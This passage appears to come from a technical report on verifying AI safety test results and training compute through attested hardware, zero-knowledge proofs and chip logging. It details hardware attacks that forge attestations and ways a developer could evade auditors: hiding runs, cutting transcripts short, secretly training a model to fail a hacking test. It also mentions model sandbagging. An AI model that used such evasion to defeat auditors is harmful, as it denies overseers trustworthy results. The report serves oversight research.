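Everything so far depends on the chip's keys staying secret. The chip maker could leak them or mishandle the keys it uses to certify its chips. In March 2026 a researcher posted that he had extracted an important key from one of Intel's older platforms. Intel (2026) replied that the machine lacked the latest protections and that the work relied on flaws Intel had already addressed, some known since 2017. A chip maker could also forge a report to please a large customer, though getting caught would damage its business with other customers.

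The greater worry is people with access to the machine. In 2025 researchers published three attacks that require physical access to a server.

| Attack | What it defeated | Cost of equipment | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Memory protection in Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV | Under €50 | Intel and AMD: physical attacks are out of scope |
| WireTap | Intel's SGX on servers with older DDR4 memory, including attestation keys | About $1,000 | Intel: out of scope |
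| TEE.fail | Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP on servers with newer DDR5 memory, including some attestation keys; NVIDIA's GPU protection by way of those keys | Under $1,000 | Intel: still out of scope; AMD: no fix planned |

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed the Battering RAM attack. The university says that the weakness is in the hardware's design and that an attacker would leave no trace. SecurityWeek reported that software updates cannot fix it and that Intel advised customers to protect their machines physically. According to eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*, an attacker can use keys stolen with WireTap to forge attestation reports.

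TEE.fail matters most here because the Gemini pilot and the B200 measurements both used Intel's TDX. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines. An attacker with these keys can run AI software unprotected while producing reports that show it as protected. Intel (*TEE.fail*, 2025) and AMD (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025) both maintain that their products do not promise to prevent physical attacks.

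That position makes sense for ordinary cloud customers. Schneier explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that a TEE separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and from the customer whose data it processes. Most customers mainly fear hackers and curious administrators, and a large cloud company has little reason to send a technician to tamper with their server.

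A safety test reverses the roles if the developer runs it in its own data centre, because the party under suspicion then owns the building, employs the technicians and benefits from a low score. For the price of a laptop, the developer could extract a key and sign a score of 17% for a test that never took place. Getting the technicians to agree and keep quiet would be harder than paying for it.

In 2026 Tom's Hardware reported on Fabricked, a software-only attack with which a dishonest cloud operator could read and change protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestation reports. An auditor can refuse reports from chips with outdated firmware, but only once the chip maker has fixed the flaw and the auditor knows about it.

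In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use. Fifteen already had commercial technology behind them, but Ansari judged their readiness on the assumption that the company running the model was cooperating. None was adequate against a state-level operator.

Several defences are available, and they work best together. The test can run in a data centre that belongs to neither the developer nor the auditor. *AViD Workshop 2026* suggests enclosures that prevent tampering or at least record it. The auditor can accept signatures only from a short list of chips whose location it has inspected, and can recompute a random sample of the transcripts, so that a forger would need convincing transcripts as well as a stolen key.

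Schnabl and colleagues propose running each test on hardware from several makers, so that readers can decide which attestation to believe. But this puts the weights and the test questions in every TEE, and an attacker needs to break only one to steal them.

### The attested 17%

Suppose the developer tests checkpoint 41 in a TEE and gets an attested score of 17%. Unless someone has attacked the hardware, the score came from running that test on those weights with that set-up, and nobody changed it afterwards.

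The attestation does not cover the 23% run, which took place two weeks earlier on an ordinary GPU. Even if that run had also taken place in a TEE, the developer could have withheld the signed result. It could also run the attested test ten times and publish only the lowest score, and all ten attestations would be genuine.

The set-up is easier to verify. The TEE hashes code that includes the scaffold and the limits on tools, attempts and tokens that differed between the 17% and 23% runs. If the safety framework specifies the hash of the stronger set-up in advance, an attestation with any other hash fails the check. Someone still has to judge whether that set-up is strong enough, because the chip will also sign results from a weak one.

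The choice of weights raises a similar problem. Testers may need the version without safety training mentioned earlier, because every refusal to attempt a hacking task counts as a failure. That version has different weights, and so a different hash, from the released model. An auditor who insists on the released model's hash may therefore be measuring how often the model refuses more than what it can do. The developer would need a signed record showing how it made one version from the other, like the one in the preparation protocol.

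Attested hardware can stop the developer from hiding runs of a test if only the auditor has the questions. The auditor releases the questions only to a TEE that it has just checked, so the developer cannot run the test anywhere else. Each run requires a new release, so the auditor knows how many results to expect. If the developer switches the machine off halfway, the auditor knows that a run started but produced no score, and can treat that as a failed check.

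A private test of this kind would have shown the auditor the 23% as soon as the run ended. It would not reveal the 2,000 tests that the developer ran with its own questions. From those tests, the developer may already know that checkpoint 41 is close to the threshold, and it can submit checkpoint 40 instead.

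## Zero-knowledge proofs about private models

An attested result is only as reliable as the chip that signed it. A developer can instead compute a zero-knowledge proof from its secret weights, which an auditor can check on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights or trusting the developer's hardware. The drawback is that proving what a model did takes far longer than running it.

### The exact statement

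The basic proof shows that the holder of the weights matching a given commitment ran them on a given input and obtained a given output. The auditor sees the commitment, the input and the output, and in most systems also the model's design, such as the number and size of its layers. The weights and all the model's intermediate values stay secret.

A developer can always produce a proof that passes if its statement is true, but has only a negligible chance of doing so if the statement is false (soundness). The proof reveals nothing about the weights beyond the truth of the statement, and checking it takes much less work than repeating the original computation. Proofs with these properties are called zk-SNARKs if they require no back-and-forth between the developer and the verifier.

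Song (2026) explains in *FlashProve-Next* that a zero-knowledge proof of this type shows that the developer holds a correct record of the computation. It does not show which machine did the work or when. A developer could therefore run a test today and produce the proof in six months, once an auditor has picked that test for checking.

### How a developer makes a proof

1. The developer converts the weights to whole numbers and publishes a commitment to them. It does this once per checkpoint.
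2. It runs the converted model on the input and keeps every intermediate number.
3. Software turns each operation into equations that these numbers must satisfy. The arithmetic is modulo a large prime, meaning that only the remainder after division by the prime counts.
4. The developer proves the matrix products, which make up most of a model's work, by the sumcheck method. It proves the other functions with lookup tables.
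5. It proves that the weights in the equations are the ones it committed to.

The sumcheck method is easiest to follow in a small case. Suppose a model multiplies the activations 3, 5, 2 and 4 by the weights 1, 2, 6 and 3, and the developer reports a total of 37. The auditor cannot redo the sum, because the weights are secret and a real model has billions of them. So the developer labels the four positions with two digits, x and y, each 0 or 1, and uses formulas that give the activation a and the weight w at each position:

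a(x, y) = 3 − x + 2y

w(x, y) = 1 + 5x + y − 4xy

For example, the third position has x = 1 and y = 0, where a is 2 and w is 6. The formulas also have values when x and y are other numbers, and the auditor uses those values to catch lies:

1. The developer adds up a × w for y = 0 and y = 1, leaves x open, and sends the result, 13 + 17x − 6x².
2. The auditor puts in x = 0 and x = 1, gets 13 and 24, and confirms that they add up to 37. Then the auditor picks a random x, say 4, for which the formula gives −15.
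3. The developer fixes x at 4 and sends a × w as a formula in y, −21 + 57y − 30y².
4. The auditor puts in y = 0 and y = 1, gets −21 and 6, and confirms that they add up to −15. The auditor then picks a random y, say 3, for which the formula gives −120.
5. The developer supplies a(4, 3) = 5 and w(4, 3) = −24, and proves that both values agree with its commitments. Their product is −120, so the check succeeds.

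If the developer had claimed 38, it would have had to send a different formula in step 1. Two different formulas of this type agree for at most two values of x, so a random x would almost certainly leave the developer with another false claim to defend in the next step. After the last round, it would need a value that its commitments do not support. If the auditor picks x from 2⁶⁴ possible values, the chance of a lie succeeding in any one round is about one in nine quintillion. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 16 million terms needs 24 rounds.

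Models also use functions that are not sums of products, such as the one that turns scores into probabilities. For these, the two sides agree on a public table that lists every allowed input with its correct output, and the developer proves that every pair it used is in the table. One common method gives each pair a number and compares two sums at a random point z. The first sum has one term for each use of a pair, and the second is computed from the table and a count of how often each row was used. If the developer used the pairs numbered 5, 5 and 8, then 1/(z−5) + 1/(z−5) + 1/(z−8) must equal 2/(z−5) + 1/(z−8). If the developer used a pair that is not in the table, the two sums would almost certainly differ.

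To tie the weights to the commitment, some systems first encode them with an error-correcting code, so that changing one weight changes a large share of the encoded list. The developer puts the encoded list into a Merkle tree and opens a few random positions. Without the code, a random check would almost never hit a single changed weight.

The developer's software derives each random number by hashing everything it has sent so far, so no auditor needs to be present to pick them. This is safe here, unlike in sampling audits, because each private retry by a cheating developer has almost no chance of success. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) puts the error per round of one such proof system at 2⁻¹⁰³, or about one in 10³¹.

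The formulas in the example would reveal information about the weights, so a zero-knowledge system masks the formulas with random values. Sable leaves out the masking, and Solberg calculates that Sable would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs.

### Why proving takes so much longer than running

According to Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, GPUs have special circuits for multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but proofs use numbers of 31 to 256 bits and need a remainder after each multiplication. The software mostly has to do these calculations on the GPU's slower general-purpose units.

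A proof must also account for every intermediate number the model computes, and these far outnumber the weights. For a text of 16,384 tokens and a model with 32 billion weights, Solberg counts about 600 billion numbers to commit to and 700 billion table lookups.

The developer then has to encode and hash all of this. Xia and colleagues cite a case in which committing to 1.1 gigabytes of numbers and proving a claim about them took 463 seconds on a powerful server processor. Finally, the data often does not fit in the GPU's memory, so the software keeps moving it in and out.

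Rounding can also make the same model give slightly different results on different runs, so there is no single correct answer to prove. Developers therefore prove the results of a whole-number version of the model. They also have to keep every total below the prime used in the proof. Modulo 97, for example, 134 counts as 37, so without this limit a developer could pass off one as the other. Solberg uses a prime of about two billion, and some totals in a long text reach about half of that.

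Verification takes much less computation if the checker may see the weights. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a server does the matrix products, and the user's computer checks them and does the rest of the work. With the 400-billion-weight model Llama 4, a laptop received and checked 7 to 15 tokens a second, with almost no extra work for the server. The method requires a coded copy of the weights that anyone can verify, so it suits open models. A developer that keeps its weights secret needs the slower kind of proof.

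### From GPT-2 to 400 billion weights

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposed the use of zero-knowledge proofs most relevant to this report. A developer would prove that its model produced each answer on a benchmark, then combine the proofs into a certificate for the whole score. Buyers could check the certificate without seeing the weights. The method could handle only small models, so the paper is mainly of interest for introducing the idea.

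The table shows how far provers have come. The figures come from different machines and set-ups, so they give only a rough comparison.

| System | Model | Reported proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML (2024) | GPT-2, 81 million weights | 3,652 seconds on a 128-core cloud machine | Yes |
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion weights | 803 seconds for one pass over 2,048 tokens, on one GPU | Yes |
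| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | 21.8 seconds on an ordinary server | Yes |
| Seal, Then Sample (2026) | 70 billion weights | 1,259 seconds for 5 of the model's 163 blocks | No |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, on one GPU | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion weights, about 17 billion used per token | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens in batches, on one GPU | Yes |

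zkLLM needed more than 13 minutes for a text that its model could read in well under a second. For two years, that was about the largest model for which anyone had proved a complete pass while hiding the weights.

### What FlashProve proves

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives two reasons for wanting proofs of inference. A reseller may have substituted a cheaper model, or an attacker may have changed the text on its way to the user.

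Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta (no relation to the Maverick system above). Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, give the main figures:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Speed on one NVIDIA H100 GPU | About 110 tokens a second in batches of 24 requests; 17 for a single request |
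| GPU time compared with running the model | About 70 to 95 times as much |
| Longest text per request | 1,024 tokens |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 megabytes |
| Time to check a proof, without a GPU | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads; 21 seconds on one |
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, enough for about 16 million requests |

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve would take about nine seconds. Part of the gain comes from Maverick being a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token. FlashProve's work grows with the roughly 17 billion weights in use, so at the same speed per weight, a model that used all 400 billion for every token would take about 24 times as long. FlashProve also proves requests in batches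 after the replies are finished, and it loads the weights in sections so that they never all have to fit on the GPU at once.

The headline speed counts input tokens, but by default the proof confirms only one output token. According to Solberg, that token is the one the model ranks highest after processing the text in the window. This suits a demonstration that a particular model is answering, but a safety transcript contains thousands of tokens generated by the model. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply against a looser rule, which leaves a dishonest developer some room to replace one token with another that also passes.

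FlashProve covers only greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its highest-ranked token, so it does not cover the two runs in the example, which sampled tokens at a temperature of 1.0. Solberg also notes that FlashProve accepts a reply that has been cut short as if it were complete. In a hacking test, a developer could end a transcript just before the model found the flag, and the proof would still be valid. Solberg's Sable prevents this by proving the whole reply, including the random choices and the rule for stopping, but it does not hide the weights.

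The proof also concerns an integer copy of the model, made from a 4-bit version of the weights. On two sets of text, this copy's top token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. If each position had an independent 6.8% chance of differing, a 100-token reply would match in full less than 0.1% of the time. A developer that wanted strict proofs would therefore have to run its safety tests on the integer copy and then show that the copy was as capable as the released model. Quantized copies in a TEE raise the same problem.

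The verification software also needs checking. Anthropic wrote computer-checked proofs of the main security guarantees in Lean, partly because its model Claude helped build the system and Claude's design choices can be hard to audit. But Anthropic does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match. It supplies a slow reference verifier written in Lean, and the fast verifier used in practice gave the same answer on every test proof. The program that generates the proofs has no formal guarantee. A bug in it could not make a correct verifier accept a false statement, but it could leak the weights.

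Finally, FlashProve's commitment is different from the weight hash in an approval record, and a proof does not show that the two refer to the same weights. Someone would have to link them when the developer makes the commitment, for instance by having a TEE compute both from the same files and sign the pair.

### Proving 100 million tokens

The auditor could ask the developer to prove the whole 23% run, which had 100 tasks with five attempts each. If the attempts averaged 200,000 tokens, the transcripts would contain 100 million tokens. At 111 tokens a second, FlashProve would need about 900,000 seconds, or 250 GPU-hours, to process them. This would cost about $750 at $3 per GPU-hour, and a hundred GPUs would finish in two and a half hours.

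There would be nearly 98,000 proofs, filling 1.8 terabytes. At 21 seconds each, checking them would take about 570 hours on one processor thread, but an auditor could finish in about a day on a machine that checked 24 at a time.

FlashProve cannot do this yet, because the transcripts are too long. The model's choice at token 150,000 can depend on everything before it, so the developer cannot cut the transcript into pieces of 1,024 tokens and prove each one separately. Sable handles 16,384 tokens, but at that length about half of its work goes into attention, which relates each token to all the earlier ones, and that work grows with the square of the length. The estimate also assumes that one proof can confirm every token in its window. If the developer needed a separate proof for each token, as under the default setting, the same run would take about 256,000 GPU-hours, or 29 years on one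 GPU.

Even at the lower figure, proving all 2,000 runs of this size would keep about 230 GPUs busy for the whole quarter. The developer could instead log every transcript and prove only the runs that support a release and those the auditor picks at random.

### Spot-checking the ordinary software

FlashProve-Next, also from November 2026, avoids the whole-number copy. Despite the name, it comes from an independent researcher, Liang Song, not from Anthropic. Song objects that customers don't use the whole-number model. The two models will sometimes disagree, leaving an honest company unable to produce a proof. Each failure would also reveal a little about the model's hidden activations, which could add up over many requests.

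In Song's design, the company commits once to the weights it serves, together with the number format, hidden prompts, sampling rule and allowed rounding error for each operation. It then serves customers with its usual software, which records data at certain points in the computation. After each reply, a background program commits to the record, and hashing selects some blocks of the computation and some of the generated tokens. The company proves, without revealing the data, that each selected block follows from its recorded inputs to within the allowed rounding error.

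The result depends on how much cheating the company's customers are willing to tolerate. By default, a reply can pass if just under half of the computation is wrong, or if just under half of its tokens break the sampling rule. Stricter limits need more samples:

| Share of the reply that may be wrong | Blocks and tokens to check | Proving cost compared with the default |
|---|---|---|
| Just under 50% | 315 | 1 |
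| Just under 30% | 615 | 1.95 times |
| Just under 20% | 981 | 3.1 times |
| Just under 10% | 2,073 | 6.6 times |

This requires more samples than an ordinary sampling audit because the company can retry in private, and Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts. If an outside source supplies the random value after the company has committed, 153 samples are enough at the default limit, although the target chance of error is then one in a million instead of one in a trillion.

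Song chose the defaults to catch companies that are trying to save money. Sending a request to a cheaper model makes nearly every block wrong, so the check would catch it. Replacing 49% of the tokens would escape detection, but it saves at most about half of the computing and requires keeping both models loaded. A developer that wants to hide a dangerous ability may need to change very little. In a transcript of 200,000 tokens, even the 10% limit leaves up to 20,000 tokens unprotected, and one changed command at the right moment could make the model miss the flag. Song says the system does not try to prevent small changes to the output or false results from outside tools.

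So FlashProve-Next is much better suited to checking what customers receive than to checking safety transcripts. It is also an early prototype. The largest model for which Song reports a complete proof at the full outside-seed sample count has 0.6 billion weights, and proving a reply took about 103 times as long as generating it. Song therefore envisions proving about 1% of replies. Recording the data slowed a model with four billion weights by 1% to 13%, depending on the load. In tests on five models, the rounding limits rejected none of 1.85 million honest blocks.

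### Proofs about training

An auditor might also want proof of how the developer trained a model, for example that the developer used the declared data or did the extra training meant to make the model refuse dangerous requests. For every training step, the developer would have to prove the forward pass through the model, the backward pass that calculates how to change the weights, and the change itself.

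*VeriLoRA* (2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs to low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that uses less computation because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step took 122 to 249 seconds on one GPU for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds a step, proving 1,000 steps would take 69 hours. A later system, VFT, needs 17 to 31 seconds a step on two to four GPUs and combines the steps into one certificate. Nobody has come close to proving the full training of a large model, which changes all of the weights and uses far more data.

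Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, leave the training steps out and prove a result of the training instead:

1. The auditor chooses a way of scoring, and the acceptable range of scores.
2. The developer fixes the equations for that score and commits to the weights.
3. Only then does the auditor reveal the test texts.
4. The developer proves the score that the committed weights get on those texts.

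The order prevents the developer from training the checkpoint on the auditor's test. The computation required does not depend on how long training took. For a text of 512 tokens, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking took under half a second. These times cover only the main operations, which the prototype measured separately, so a full proof would take longer.

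The score can measure how well the model predicts a text, how often it picks the right answer, or how strongly it leans towards refusing a request. Such scores would suit a fixed-answer test of knowledge about biological weapons. A hacking test is harder because each of the model's commands changes what it reads next, so nobody can write the texts in advance. The developer also sees the questions after committing to a checkpoint, so the auditor needs new ones for the next. A TEE can keep the questions secret, which lets the auditor reuse them.

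The score also doesn't show how the developer trained the model. If two developers committed to identical checkpoints, one trained on the declared data and the other on stolen data, both proofs would pass.

### Valid proofs about hollow models

A proof confirms that the committed weights produced the output, whatever those weights are. In *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026), Gong, Liu and Li show how a company can exploit this when the model's design is public and its weights are secret. The company can declare a very large model but fill much of it with zeros or other trivial patterns, which removes most of the computation. The commitment is genuine and every proof passes, so someone who checks only the proofs cannot tell the hollow model from a real one.

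Gong, Liu and Li are mainly concerned with companies that exaggerate the size of their models and charge accordingly. They found that several prominent sources on blockchains and cryptocurrencies describe zero-knowledge proofs as if they measured computing effort. A regulator could make the same mistake by using the proofs to estimate a model's size or the amount of computing behind it.

For safety tests, the corresponding worry is the model swap described earlier, in which the developer proves a score of 17% for a weak model and sells a stronger one. The remedy is to require the developer to use the same commitment for the test and the product. Customers would notice if the product were the weak model, and each reply could include a proof that it came from the model in the published commitment. For this reason, *AViD Workshop 2026* recommends proofs of which version is running, which would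 show whether it is the model that outside parties evaluated or a modified one to which the results no longer apply.

This is the most promising use of the technology for AI safety, and it does not need a proof for every reply. If customers or inspectors picked 100 replies at random from a month's traffic and required a proof of each, a developer that served the stronger model for 5% of replies would have less than a 1% chance of avoiding detection. Anthropic's token signing, by contrast, lets Anthropic trace an output to the weights that produced it, but outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for the result.

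### What a proof of a score leaves open

Even if FlashProve worked perfectly and had no length limit, it would prove only part of the claim "checkpoint 41 scored 17% on the hacking test". The proof shows that the model's weights produced its tokens, but it does not verify what the model read, including the replies from the target computer. An attested machine or an outside party would therefore still have to run the target.

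The score also depends on the grading program. An auditor who has the 100 transcripts can grade them without any proof. If the transcripts are too dangerous to show, the developer would also have to prove that the grader, run on the hidden transcripts, found 17 successes. That is manageable if the grader is a program that looks for a flag. If the grader is a language model, the developer has to prove that model's computation as well.

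The set-up is part of the input, so a proof can confirm that the model received a certain prompt and number of tokens. As with attestation, someone still has to judge whether the set-up and the test were good enough, and the proof would not expose sandbagging.

The developer could also prove the result of the 17% run and never mention the 23% run. In principle, a developer could prove that no logged run of this test on these weights scored above 20%, because a proof can cover every entry under a tree head without opening any of them. The auditor would then not need the search through labels described earlier, and the other scores would stay secret. The proof would not cover unlogged runs.

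## Records and attestation of training compute

An auditor who samples jobs to find unlogged tests needs job records that the developer cannot edit. Researchers hope to provide these records through compute accounting, which tracks how much calculation computers carry out. They designed most of the methods for training runs, which use far more chips than tests do and are harder to hide.

### Why safety rules depend on compute

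Several laws use training compute as an early, rough sign of how capable a model will be. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOPs. A developer that understates its compute could avoid these duties. Aguirre and Millet (2024) point out in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* that regulators have to trust what developers tell them about training.

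The H100, a common NVIDIA GPU, can do about 10¹⁵ FLOPs a second. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOPs therefore takes at least 27.8 million GPU-hours, or 116 days on 10,000 GPUs, and longer in practice because training does not reach the chips' full speed. Based on FlashProve's published figures, the 23% run, at 100 million tokens, would take about three GPU-hours on a model like Llama 4 Maverick.

Compute records could also show whether a company has slowed down when it says it has. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in late July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that a company could evade nearly every rule for pacing AI development by using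 chips that nobody monitors. That includes rules that never mention compute, such as a ban on using a new model for the company's own research in its first few months.

### Proof-of-learning and how to forge it

Hengrui Jia, Mohammad Yaghini and others proposed proof-of-learning in 2021 to settle disputes over who had trained a model. The trainer keeps a transcript, which someone who stole only the final weights would not have. It contains the data in the order the model processed it, the settings, and the checkpoints saved along the way. The checker picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training steps between each pair, and compares the result with the later checkpoint.

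The repeated training never gives exactly the recorded weights, because of rounding. The checker therefore compares the error with the distance that training moved the weights:

e = |Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ| / ½(|Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁| + |Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁|)

Here Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are the recorded checkpoints, Ŵᵢ is the result of the repeat, and the bars mean distance. If training moved the weights by 10 and the repeat ends 0.2 away from the recorded checkpoint, e is about 2%. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* reports that differences between types of GPU prevent an exact repeat. It proposes training in a more precise number format and rounding the results.

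Other researchers soon found ways to forge these transcripts, described in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023). A forger can choose supposedly random starting weights that are already close to the final ones, or construct training data that pushes the weights in a chosen direction. A forger can also join the beginning of one run to the end of another, which hides the data used in the second run before the splice.

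Proof-of-learning was meant to stop forgers with less computing power than the original trainer. That assumption is reasonable for thieves, since a thief who could afford the whole training run would not need to steal the model. But a developer that wants to hide its training data from a regulator has already paid for the run and may be willing to spend as much again to produce a false training record.

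### Shavit's plan for chips that log their own work

A transcript is useful to a regulator only if the regulator knows that the training run took place. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed getting that information from the chips:

1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software pauses the work and hashes the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory. The chip stores the hash or sends it, signed, to a server that the inspectors trust.
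2. The company keeps a transcript of every training run.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
4. For each hash, the company has to produce a transcript, and the inspectors test whether that training would have led to those weights.
5. Countries that make chips track who buys them, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

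The moments have to be random because a company that knew the schedule could load false weights just before each hash.

Suppose a rule limits training runs to 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, and a company with 100,000 H100s secretly does twice that much. Hashes from the first half wouldn't show a violation, since the company could have stopped there. If the second half took a year, it would occupy about 4,000 chips, or 4% of the company's H100s. At an average of one hash every ten days, 95% of those chips would have logged at least one in the past month. Each inspected chip would have a 3.8% chance of holding evidence, so inspecting 60 chips over a year would give a 90% chance of finding some.

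Smaller runs are much harder to catch. If the limit were set at the size of GPT-3, whose training took about 400 times less compute, inspectors would have to carry out about 24,000 inspections. For runs of around 10²⁵ FLOPs anywhere in the world, Shavit estimated about 232 inspectors would be enough, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

Shavit presented the plan as a design with unsolved problems. Companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. The chip's software could not distinguish AI training from other heavy work such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. Shavit also assumed that most attacks on the hardware would leave damage that inspectors could find. The Battering RAM attack casts doubt on this assumption, although it targets server processors, not AI chips.

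Chips with built-in sealed logging do not exist yet. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that even the H100 lacks it, and that whoever controls the machine can reset, forge or suppress the chip's activity counters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that hashing weights on the chip was one to five years away.

### Testing which data a model learned from

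Step 4 of Shavit's plan needs a way to recognise a false transcript without repeating all the training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud developed two methods for this.

The first prevents the developer from choosing convenient starting weights or a convenient order for the data. A seed, the number that determines both, has to come from the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r)

Here d₁ to dₐ are the training texts, H is a hash function, ‖ means joining end to end, and r is a short number the developer may choose to allow several experiments. Changing one character in one text gives a completely different seed, and so different starting weights and a different order of texts. A developer that invents a dataset afterwards would need that dataset's seed to fit the checkpoints it already has, and no known method of achieving this is better than guessing.

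The second method relies on short-lived memorization. Just after a model trains on a text, it predicts that text better than similar texts it has never processed, and this advantage fades as training continues. The checker measures the advantage as the model's average error on unseen texts minus its error on the text being checked. If a transcript lists a text as used between checkpoints 6 and 7, the advantage should jump at checkpoint 7. A forger who fills a gap by averaging two real checkpoints produces weights that lack this jump.

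Choi and colleagues tested this mainly on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, trained on 8.8 billion tokens. The memorization test detected the averaged checkpoints using 1% of the data. In the simulated gluing attack, the distance between checkpoints jumped, and the model abruptly lost its memory of the texts from before the join. The new tests would take about 1.3% as much compute as the training, not counting any segments the checker repeats.

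Extra data is a bigger problem, because the checker cannot test for texts it does not know about. Repeating a segment of training reveals additions, even when the developer added only 5% from a different source. But the checker has to pick the right segment, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would escape detection. A developer could use this gap to secretly train a model to refuse or fail the 100 tasks of a hacking test, which might need very little data.

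The method also does not work for reinforcement learning, in which the model's own attempts become training data, so nobody can hash the data before the run begins. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes the same limit, which has become more serious as developers use more reinforcement learning. The checker must also receive the data, code and weights, and have hardware that can repeat part of the training.

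### A training record signed by a security chip

A developer could have hardware sign a record of a training run as it happens, rather than reconstruct the run afterwards. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and the company Mithril Security demonstrated this in July 2024 with a program called AICert. It uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in most servers. TPMs are older and simpler than the protected areas used for attested tests, and they do not encrypt the machine's memory.

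As in remote attestation, the TPM records hashes of the software as the machine starts. AICert then adds hashes of the training procedure, the data and the finished weights, and binds them together in a signed certificate. Anyone who has the data or the weights can check them against the certificate.

Aguirre and Millet call AICert's certificates unforgeable, but no third party had audited the system, and its robustness was untested. It ran only on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which uses a virtual TPM, so anyone checking a certificate also has to trust Microsoft. It accepted only data publicly available online and covered only fine-tuning, as a stand-in for a full training run.

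A training run on 10,000 GPUs involves about 1,250 machines with eight GPUs each. The machines constantly exchange results, and some fail and need replacing. A record of the whole run would have to link the certificates of all the machines and cover the data passing between them. The slowdown from protecting the GPUs may be acceptable, judging by the modest one that Asad and Grunseid found for training on one machine.

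A complete set of certificates would establish how much compute went into one model, but it would not rule out other training runs, because the developer could leave AICert off for those.

### Evidence from cables, memory and power supplies

If the developer owns the chips and the chip makers have not built in trustworthy logging, inspectors can attach their own equipment. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to check both that the declared work is what the company says it is and that there is no undeclared work in known or hidden data centres.

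| Source of evidence | How it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps on the cables between chips | Inspectors repeat a declared job and compare the data the chips exchanged | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Checks of chip memory | Show whether the memory holds only the declared model | Still experimental |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Give an estimate of total work to compare with the declared jobs | Small jobs fit within the margin of error |
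| Guards, cameras and inspections | Stop the company from moving cables or replacing equipment | Needs constant access to the site |

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combines these into one system. Network taps record what passes between the machines and give the inspectors only signed hashes, while the developer keeps the data. The inspectors later pick records at random, and the developer feeds them into an isolated computer on its premises. That computer checks the records and releases only an answer in an agreed form. This is the commit-then-sample method from the chapter on audits, except that the inspectors' equipment creates the commitments, so the developer cannot choose what to record.

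Cankaya designed the system for rival governments that expect each other to cheat. It does not rely on any chip that both sides would have to trust, and the inspectors would build their own taps. It should also work with existing AI chips and take weeks or months to install, because the next generation of chips is years away. Cankaya wants it to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

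A mismatch between a tap's hash and the company's record could come from cheating, faulty software or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. The system won't deter cheating if the company can always blame a malfunction, but the agreement will collapse if inspectors treat every fault as a violation. Cankaya therefore wants trials to identify the usual causes of false alarms, and an agreed procedure for investigating each mismatch.

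Power measurement has advanced since 2025. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares the current a GPU draws with a reference recording. Its method flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows in which the GPU was doing prohibited training, and it detected all 188 hidden episodes. However, the check can fail without warning if the reference recording is corrupt. A developer could secretly train while making the reference, so that it includes the prohibited training, so inspectors need to make the recording themselves.

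Baker and colleagues expect technical checks like these to remain open to evasion until researchers solve a long list of problems. One of these problems is estimating how much power a job should use, so that inspectors can tell hidden work from an inefficient program.

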